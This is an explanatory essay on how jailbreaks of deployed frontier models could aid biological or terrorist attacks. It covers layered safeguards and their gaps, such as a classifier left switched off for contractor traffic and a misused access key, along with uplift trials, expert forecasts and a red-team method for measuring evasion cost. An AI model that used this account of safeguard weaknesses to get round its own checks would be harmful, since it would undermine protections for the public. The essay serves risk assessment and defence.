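# Biological and terrorist misuse risk from jailbreaks over the life of a deployed AI model

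## What jailbreaks are and why a released model stays exposed to them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks of frontier models, the most capable of their time, matter most here because some of these models can answer biology questions well enough to help a person make a weapon. The developer usually runs such a model on its own servers with safeguards in place and sells access to the public. Anyone with an account can then keep trying to get past the safeguards for as long as the developer offers the model.

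Suppose, as a harmless example, that a school gives its pupils a homework assistant and sets it up never to write their essays. The safeguards are all the measures meant to stop pupils from getting essays from it, including its training to decline, a filter that looks for essay-like text, the school login and the teacher who reads the logs. If a pupil finds a wording that produces an opening paragraph on one novel but fails on every other book, that wording is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a wording that produces nearly any essay, about as good as the assistant would write without restrictions.

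The baseline is what a pupil could hand in without this assistant, using the library, the web and other available chatbots. Uplift is the improvement over that baseline. If pupils who have never taken the course pass 30% of the time without the assistant and 45% of the time with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. These two figures can give very different impressions, because a factor of 1.5 on a baseline of one in a million is still a very small chance.

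Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a trial of this kind in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which could use the internet but no Claude model, scored 25% on the graders' rubric. Participants with Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. All of them still made critical failures, and the trial did not test whether they could carry out their plans in a laboratory.

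A novice attacker is a person or small group with little relevant training and little money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, so its novices have some technical training.

A universal jailbreak would help a non-expert much more than a narrow one. Anthropic expects a biological weapons project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers along the way. A narrow jailbreak supplies one answer and leaves the attacker stuck at the next question. Anthropic therefore worries most about what it called, in a May 2025 safeguards report, "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a domain. Jailbreaks vary in how universal and how effective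 they are, and many also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a novice could get a usable plan in one sitting and then carry it out alone. If a novice could, brief and partial jailbreaks are more dangerous than this reasoning implies.

### Why safe release now rests on the safeguards

Until the middle of 2025, developers could defend a release by saying that the model lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all dropped this defence for their most powerful models within a few months. They now said that these models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, but that release was safe because classifiers or filters blocked dangerous answers and security prevented theft of the model's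 files. Stein-Perlman found decent evidence that the blocking worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and thin evidence at the other two. He was more critical of security, where the companies either did not claim to be secure against hacker groups or made claims he considered dubious.

OpenAI grades capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which High is one level below Critical, the top. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, its first release rated High in biology and chemistry, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (a system card is the document on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating the following month. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it deployed the additional safeguards anyway. In this sense, the rating is a decision to treat a model as dangerous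 before anyone can prove that it is.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use one with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches CB-2 when a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

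In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that Anthropic had changed CB-2 from covering models that could "significantly help" such attackers to covering models that "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Under the old wording, the June finding would put Mythos 5 very close to crossing CB-2.

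The ratings have not changed since October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, rates its newest flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubted that they deserved Critical but was not confident of it. Anthropic again decided that its November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, do not reach CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test result would have changed its decision. The complaint seems fair. Graders in one trial estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for an earlier model, but an outsider cannot tell how far either figure is from the CB-2 threshold.

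Anthropic has told prospective investors much the same about known weapons. Its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), describes capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking such weapons. The filing also acknowledges that people have bypassed the safeguards.

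### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss. The safeguards differ in when they act and whom they stop.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It stops people who simply ask, but is much less effective against anyone who looks up a known jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that highly effective universal jailbreaks are easy to find on the web and defeat the refusals of most models without classifiers. Refusals can also weaken from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off and found that an early variant rarely refused one set of dangerous requests (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full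 production safeguards had refused throughout, so the safeguards outside the model would have made up for the early variant's weak refusals.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design. A probe that needs very little computation examines the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes any that look suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Together, the two stages add about 1% to computing costs. Classifiers can stop many jailbreaks that defeat refusal training, because the attacker must both fool the model and get the dangerous text past a separate system.

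Classifiers struggle with biology because much dangerous biology looks like ordinary biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because capable attackers disguise dangerous tasks as routine research. This is safe, but it also blocks legitimate work. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026, reported that Claude's restrictions had hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. Developers thus face steady pressure to loosen the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, while claiming equal robustness. The classifiers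 still block most biology research tasks, which an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead.

A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and talked with its models. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said it now considered other such gaps more likely.

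Account bans interrupt users who come back week after week, as Anthropic expects a novice to do. But a ban usually follows the conversation that prompted it. Digital Trends reported that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that experts who later read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved, but their owners had already seen the answers. A banned user can also open another account unless something ties accounts to a real person.

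Identity checks supply that tie and let a developer give scientists answers it withholds from the public. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as its general model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and OpenAI offers it only to organisations that show a legitimate life-science mission and control over who uses it. Such checks keep out most strangers but do less against a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory or a thief with an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic considers this route unlikely but not implausible, and a milder version has already happened. In spring 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw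 to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking its answers.

A developer that reviews logs later can find what the live filters missed, because it has more time and can look at whole conversations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude write a short assessment of each conversation, hidden from the user, across much of its traffic. According to company figures for Fable 5 reported in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessments catch 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates are measured against another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both systems miss. The assessments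 don't block anything themselves, but the developer can use them to decide whom to ban and what to repair.

### Why one test before release cannot settle the matter

Before releasing a model, a developer hires a red team to try to defeat its safeguards and report how they did it. The test covers one version of the model with one set of safeguards, attacked by the people who took part in the weeks available. Anthropic states in its policy that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Four things keep changing after the test ends.

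The public finds new jailbreaks because it is larger than any red team and has no deadline, and anyone who finds one can share it. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told the Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. Finding jailbreaks is also becoming easier. In October, Anthropic (2026) found that its automated system matched or beat the best human entries against its biology classifiers within two days.

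Developers fix jailbreaks, which lowers the risk again after a delay. Anthropic reported in February that it had fixed every jailbreak it knew of except the most recent, and that the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. It also changes its classifiers to save money, so the safeguards running six months after release differ from the ones the red team attacked.

Fixing a jailbreak stops attackers from using it to get more answers, but they keep the answers they already have and the progress they made with them. An attacker who had three months of good help before the fix is much further along than one who starts the day after it, even though both now face the same safeguards.

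The uplift from a guarded model depends partly on what other models are available. If a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, the guarded model's uplift falls, even though the model itself hasn't changed and the world is no safer. OpenAI's framework, as Stein-Perlman quotes it, allows the company to adjust its own safeguards in such a case if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

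Stein-Perlman thinks misuse through a developer's own service is a fairly small problem. He argues that everyone will notice the misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and that in the worst case companies can stop offering the models widely. Anthropic, by contrast, prioritizes biological attacks partly because they may come without early warning. Stein-Perlman's argument holds only if somebody is watching for misuse and can act in time.

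The developer therefore first estimates how much risk the model adds over the baseline, and updates the estimate as the four quantities change. It then monitors for misuse and new jailbreaks, and repairs the safeguards when it finds a serious one. If the repair is too slow or fails, it restricts the dangerous capabilities to vetted users or withdraws the model entirely. The developer of an open-weight model can only make the estimate, and has to do so before release, because it cannot monitor or recall the copies.

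## What a jailbroken model adds to a biological or terrorist attack

How much a jailbroken model helps depends on the attack. A novice who wants to cause an epidemic faces months of laboratory work, with new questions throughout. Someone who wants to set off a crude bomb, drive a vehicle into a crowd or use a simple poison needs a few answers at most and can act within days.

Suppose a universal jailbreak appears on 1 March and the developer repairs it on 15 March. An attacker who began a six-month biological project on 1 March has had two weeks of help and must manage the other 24 without it. A would-be bomber who needed three answers had them on the first afternoon, so the repair does not affect him. Response time is the time from when a serious jailbreak appears until the developer repairs it or cuts off access. It therefore matters greatly for biological attacks but hardly at all for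 simple ones. To stop the bomber, the developer has to block his questions as he asks them, or notice the conversation and alert the police before he acts.

The biological attacker could try to ask all his questions in the first two weeks, before the developer repairs the jailbreak. This works for the questions he can foresee, but a beginner discovers many of his questions only when an experiment fails. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Those with AI models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day each, or roughly 850 over the whole period. Many of these prompts were surely unnecessary. Still, a novice who works this way has to keep returning to the model, and each return gives the developer another chance to catch him.

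A crude bomb may kill a few people or a few dozen, whereas forecasts of biological risk concern epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Developers therefore build their strongest safeguards around biology, although simple attacks are far more common.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Two attacks in the United States in 2025 show that an attacker who acts quickly may ask a chatbot for little help. On 1 January a soldier blew up a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, moments after shooting himself, and seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about buying fireworks in the days before. OpenAI said ChatGPT's responses contained information already available on the internet and included warnings against illegal activity. In May a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs killed the bomber and injured four other people. According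 to a federal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had used an AI chat program to research powerful explosions. Officials described no jailbreak in either case.

If these accounts are right, better protection against jailbreaks would not have prevented either attack. The Las Vegas attacker could have found the same information with a search engine, so the model probably helped him little, though it may have saved him time. A jailbreak could matter more to someone whose questions the safeguards block. Even that person can learn a lot without the model, because instructions for crude weapons have circulated in print and online for decades.

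An organised group can use a model for longer projects outside biology. In September 2026 Anthropic reported attempts to use Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, including missiles and armed drones. One case was in Yemen, and Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, concluded from the context that the Houthi militia was behind it. Software development takes many sessions, so the model's developer has more chances to interrupt it than to stop a bomber who asks three questions.

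No terrorist is publicly known to have used a chatbot to carry out a biological attack. The nearest cases involve scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2026 over worrying pathogen research. They were far from novices, and the company could not tell whether they meant harm. Anyone estimating the risk of a biological attack by a novice must therefore rely on the history of attacks before AI, trials and expert judgement.

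### Why biological attacks have mostly failed

Terrorists have seldom tried biological weapons, and most attempts have failed. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had ample money and trained scientists, released biological agents several times with no known deaths. In its best-documented attempt, the strain it had grown was harmless and its spraying equipment worked badly. The sect later killed people in the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. In 2001 letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

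Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that lack of ability has limited biological terrorism more than lack of ambition. Aum Shinrikyo had the will and the money and still made basic mistakes. According to the FBI, a specialist with a professional laboratory carried out the only one of the three attacks that killed anyone. A model that could catch mistakes like Aum Shinrikyo's would remove some of the protection the public has had so far. Trials can test whether current models can do this for someone without training.

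### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 with Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 sessions of four hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They received no instruction beyond safety training, so they had to work out for themselves which procedures to follow and which supplies to use.

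The tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a novice would gain from a universal jailbreak, at least with the models of that summer.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The headline result thus depends on nine successes, and one more in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a much lower success rate with models or one more than two and a half times as high.

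The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result is weak evidence that models do not help.

After the trial ended, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which is a reason for some caution, but it uses much more of the evidence than a count of the nine people who finished.

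The participants with models also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. This partial progress matters because a real attacker does not have to stop after eight weeks.

The trial was also easier than an attack in other ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain equipment and supplies without attracting attention, combine all the steps, and then turn the result into a weapon. The 5% or 6% of participants who finished were therefore still far from having a weapon, with or without AI.

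### What has changed since 2025

A reanalysis of the trial suggests that bad advice held back many of the participants who had models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports the work of a joint team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, which read the participants' conversations and notebooks. The team looked at one task in which participants first had to choose the right materials from a stock, a purely intellectual problem that a model could in principle solve. The original analysis recorded 56 of 60 participants as requesting the right materials. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more chose the right materials but the wrong method.

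That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the practical part, and 12 of them did. The success rate was 21% of all 56 people, but 41% of those 29. Lack of practical skill looks like a much smaller obstacle on the second figure. The true rate for the whole group might be lower than 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

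They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could show greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable but uncertain, because participants who get the right advice from a newer model might still fail at the next step for another reason.

Novices may also have become better at using AI since Hong's trial, in which 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, an obvious way to get help when an experiment looks wrong. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, one of the trial's researchers argued that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because users take time to learn and other people may need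 months to build tools around a new model. The researcher still thought, based on the result, that the models of that time posed less risk than most experts had inferred from written tests.

Smaller laboratory studies are inconclusive. Anthropic ran an experiment with basic procedures in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude improved participants' performance, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's finding on written plans was more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. The institute tested the capability in a real laboratory. Its figure is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues because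 it measures plan writing, while they measured whether novices could do the work themselves.

### Trials on paper and on computers

Models help novices much more with problems that end in a written answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biological training eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The available models were of the same generation as those in Hong's trial, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 comes mainly from the kind of task and how each study scored it.

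The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison probably overstates how well the novices did against them. On many problems the models did better alone than when a novice used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

In the study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts. The study was also small, with 57 participants, ten of whom did the written tasks. But if the figure is roughly right, people could get much of the uplift without an elaborate jailbreak, despite the safeguards of mid-2025.

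Trials of complete attack plans give more mixed results. In 2023, RAND compared plans from 15 teams and found no significant difference between those made with and without AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an early OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement that chance could explain. The much larger gain in Anthropic's trial of unguarded Claude Opus 4 suggests that models have become more helpful since then.

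A large study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights shows why good instructions do not always mean uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Participants planning biological attacks had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group planned with a model from the start, a second planned without one, and a third planned without one and then revised the plan with a model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

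This design separates asking a jailbroken model for a new attack plan from using it to improve an existing one. Gupta and colleagues found that some plans written with AI contained instructions as good as an expert teacher would give, but they confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. Their result does not prove that the model added nothing in biology, but it does show that a tester who judges a model's answers to be expert may still be far from showing that an attacker would do better than before.

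The newest trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared two models with each other. Researchers asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus using either a pre-release version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Beam's users scored lower, and more of them produced plans that graders rated as worthless. The sample was too small for a statistically significant result, and the trial covered only one virus. This kind of comparison tests whether a new model increases the existing risk, so a low score for Beam does not mean that either model is harmless.

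*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from a jailbreak than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trial that finds no uplift for beginners is therefore weak evidence that a graduate student with the same jailbreak would get none. METR's author wants trials with expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and researchers have no agreed way to score success at work that nobody has done before.

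### Expert forecasts of epidemic risk

Trials cannot measure how often someone will attempt an attack and succeed, so researchers have asked people to forecast it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked for the probability that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

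Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, then surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters before they knew the results of Hong's trial, and 65 of them again afterwards. Their question also counted outbreaks that cost at least a trillion dollars and covered accidents as well as attacks, so the risk from terrorists alone must be lower than this survey's figures.

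| Assumption | Median yearly risk | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
| The same, with anti-jailbreak measures, closed model files and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | Williams and colleagues, experts |
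| After learning the result of Hong's trial | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues, all forecasters |
| A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Parry and colleagues, all forecasters |
| A later trial finds that 50% of participants succeed | 1.3% | Parry and colleagues, all forecasters |

The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is the figure most relevant to safeguards, but not all of it should be credited to jailbreak protection. For the lower figure, the experts assumed that companies protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the files closed, and that the law required DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. If a jailbreak defeated the models' protections while suppliers kept checking, the risk should lie somewhere between the two figures, but the medians do not show where.

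Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a fivefold rise in yearly risk, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet the forecasters in the second survey, whom Parry and colleagues questioned after o3 had passed the test, again started from a median of 0.3%. The panels were different, so this is only a loose comparison, but it suggests that people treat a high test score as a stronger warning when they imagine it than after it has happened.

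The forecasters also greatly overestimated how well participants would do in the trial. Their median prediction was that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters predicted 16%, about three times the true figure. After learning the result, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters expected only 7% of participants with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, which will look too low if Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the newer models.

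Nobody can check the yearly figures against history in the same way. Terrorists have not caused a large epidemic in the past fifty years, but that is unsurprising at either rate. The probability of fifty such years in a row would have been 86% if the true chance were 0.3% a year, and 47% if it were 1.5%. The forecasters also disagree widely. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The medians are useful for comparing assumptions, but none of them is a measured risk.

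### Is knowledge or skill the main obstacle?

Much of the disagreement about these numbers is about what stops a novice from making a biological weapon. A jailbroken model can supply information if that is mainly what he lacks, but its text helps less if he mainly lacks hands-on skill and the ability to notice what is going wrong. Specialists call such abilities tacit knowledge, because people learn them by doing and find them hard to write down.

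Hong's trial is the best evidence that skill is the obstacle. Novices had a well-stocked laboratory and models that did very well on written biology tests, but almost all of the novices failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how someone handles the equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Aum Shinrikyo's failures also suggest that skill is the obstacle. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk fairly limited, according to enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which cites a New York Times analysis. He expects more danger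 from models trained directly on biological data.

By contrast, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. Learning to follow a procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Only the ability to adapt a procedure or diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and point out that many people already have these, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022 alone.

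Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The best experimental support for this side comes from the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues. Nearly half of the participants who got as far as requesting materials started lab work with the wrong ones, so they would have failed even with expert lab skills.

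Hong's data support each side on a different point. Of the participants without AI, 55% learned to grow human cells, which people had expected to be hard for beginners because it requires careful handling. This fits the claim that novices can pick up basic skills quickly. But only 6.6% of the same group finished all three core tasks, so completing the full sequence is much harder than completing its easiest part. Which side is right depends mainly on whether the simplest dangerous project is more like the cell-growing task or the full sequence. Jia and colleagues say it is more like the cell-growing task, based on their own laboratory experience. Proving this publicly would require describing the project, so outsiders will probably have to judge the claim on indirect evidence.

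What a novice lacks also affects how quickly a developer must repair a jailbreak. If he mainly lacks a correct plan and a list of materials, he might get both during a short lapse in the safeguards and finish the work without the model. If he mainly lacks the judgement to correct his own mistakes, he needs the model for months, and even a slow repair would deny him much of its help. Better models could increase both risks by giving more reliable plans at the start and more useful corrections later.

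A new laboratory trial with current models would narrow the disagreement, and METR's author proposes running one about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading written test, and took a team of four more than a year. The larger problem is timing, because companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. A developer waiting for the next result therefore doesn't know how much risk it is taking. METR's author thinks this may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards. This reasoning does not apply to open-weight models.

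## Measuring how much work the safeguards cost an attacker

With enough time, somebody will get some dangerous answers out of almost any guarded model, so a developer learns more by measuring how long that takes than by testing whether it can be done. The evasion cost is the time an attacker must spend defeating the safeguards to get a given number of requests answered. If getting 50 useful answers takes 500 hours, a novice might do better to spend those hours reading. If it takes five hours, the safeguards barely slow a months-long project.

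### How a safeguard test works

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for an imaginary developer. It builds on five principles that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2025. A developer following them states which attackers and attacks its safeguards must stop, lists the safeguards, works through two steps of testing, and then assembles the evidence into an argument that the risk is acceptable. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim is to find a measure of safeguards that a developer can set a limit on and use to make a decision about release.

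Experts on the threat begin by writing requests that a real attacker would need answered. The set should cover every stage of the attacker's project, in roughly the proportions an attacker would ask about them. The people who build the safeguards must not see the set, or they might block these particular requests and little else. Some requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, but the developer can substitute safer ones if it shows that it trained the safeguards to block both kinds equally thoroughly.

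The red team then tries to get the requests answered, using any wording and taking them in any order. Each answer gets a grade from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. Bad advice also gets a 1 if the model without safeguards would have given the same advice, so the developer still needs separate trials of how much that model can help a novice.

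For each red teamer, the developer plots hours spent against requests fulfilled. The shape of this evasion-cost curve shows what kind of jailbreak the red teamer found. The hours below are invented.

| Requests fulfilled | Hours with narrow jailbreaks only | Hours with a universal jailbreak found after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 41 |
| 10 | 25 | 42 |
| 20 | 70 | 44 |
| 40 | 200 | 48 |

The red teamer with narrow jailbreaks starts faster but has to find a new jailbreak for almost every request. The second red teamer gets no requests answered for 40 hours, then gets almost all of them answered within a day. A developer that stopped this test after 30 hours would conclude that the second red teamer was harmless. This is why Clymer and colleagues want some red teamers to keep searching for months. The developer combines the red teamers' curves into a single estimate, which it can later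 convert into a yearly risk.

Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its own red teamers, they would spend their time getting back in, and the results would depend heavily on luck. In the main test, the developer therefore tells a red teamer when the system would have banned him, but lets him continue and adds a penalty to his hours. The penalty is based on how long a second red team takes to regain access after a ban. If this takes six hours on average, a red teamer who spent 200 hours and would have lost ten accounts before his fortieth answer gets 60 hours added, for a total of 260. The total for a universal jailbreak that triggers no bans stays at 48 hours. Some ways of evading identity checks are illegal, so the red team cannot try them, and experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save.

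Repairs to the safeguards cause a similar difficulty. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set in an afternoon, before the first retraining, whereas a real attacker spreads his questions over months. During the test the developer therefore also retrains after every three fulfilled requests, assuming that a novice cannot use more than three a day. This assumption is questionable, because the novices in Hong's laboratory trial sent many more prompts a day than that. If even ten of an attacker's daily prompts get dangerous answers he can use, the test overstates how well the safeguards work.

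The method suits long projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few answers, and the would-be bomber with three questions needs only the first row of the table. They also leave threats that unfold too quickly for a repair as an open problem.

### What makes a test trustworthy

A test overstates how much work it takes to evade the safeguards if the red teamers are less skilled than the attackers. Red teamers should have at least as much skill, money, time and motivation as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would choose contractors based on their record of defeating safeguards, and add a public bounty programme to attract people with different ideas. The contractors would earn a wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer would drop those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should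 own shares in the company or gain from the release, because anyone who did would profit from failing to defeat the safeguards.

The red team also needs everything a novice attacker could obtain, including other AI models, any public description of the safeguards, and any jailbreak that someone has posted or put up for sale. Available jailbreaks matter because a novice with no jailbreaking skill can use an expert's work.

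The red team's work is easier than an attacker's in some ways. Red teamers can pick the easiest requests first, and they learn the grade of each answer as they submit it. An attacker has to ask whatever the project requires, and may discover only weeks later that an answer was wrong. A developer could make the test more realistic by penalising wrong submissions, but this works only if the red teamers don't already know the right answers. The red team's work is harder in other ways, because real attackers may outnumber the red teamers and can break the law. The developer has to judge whether these two kinds of error cancel out.

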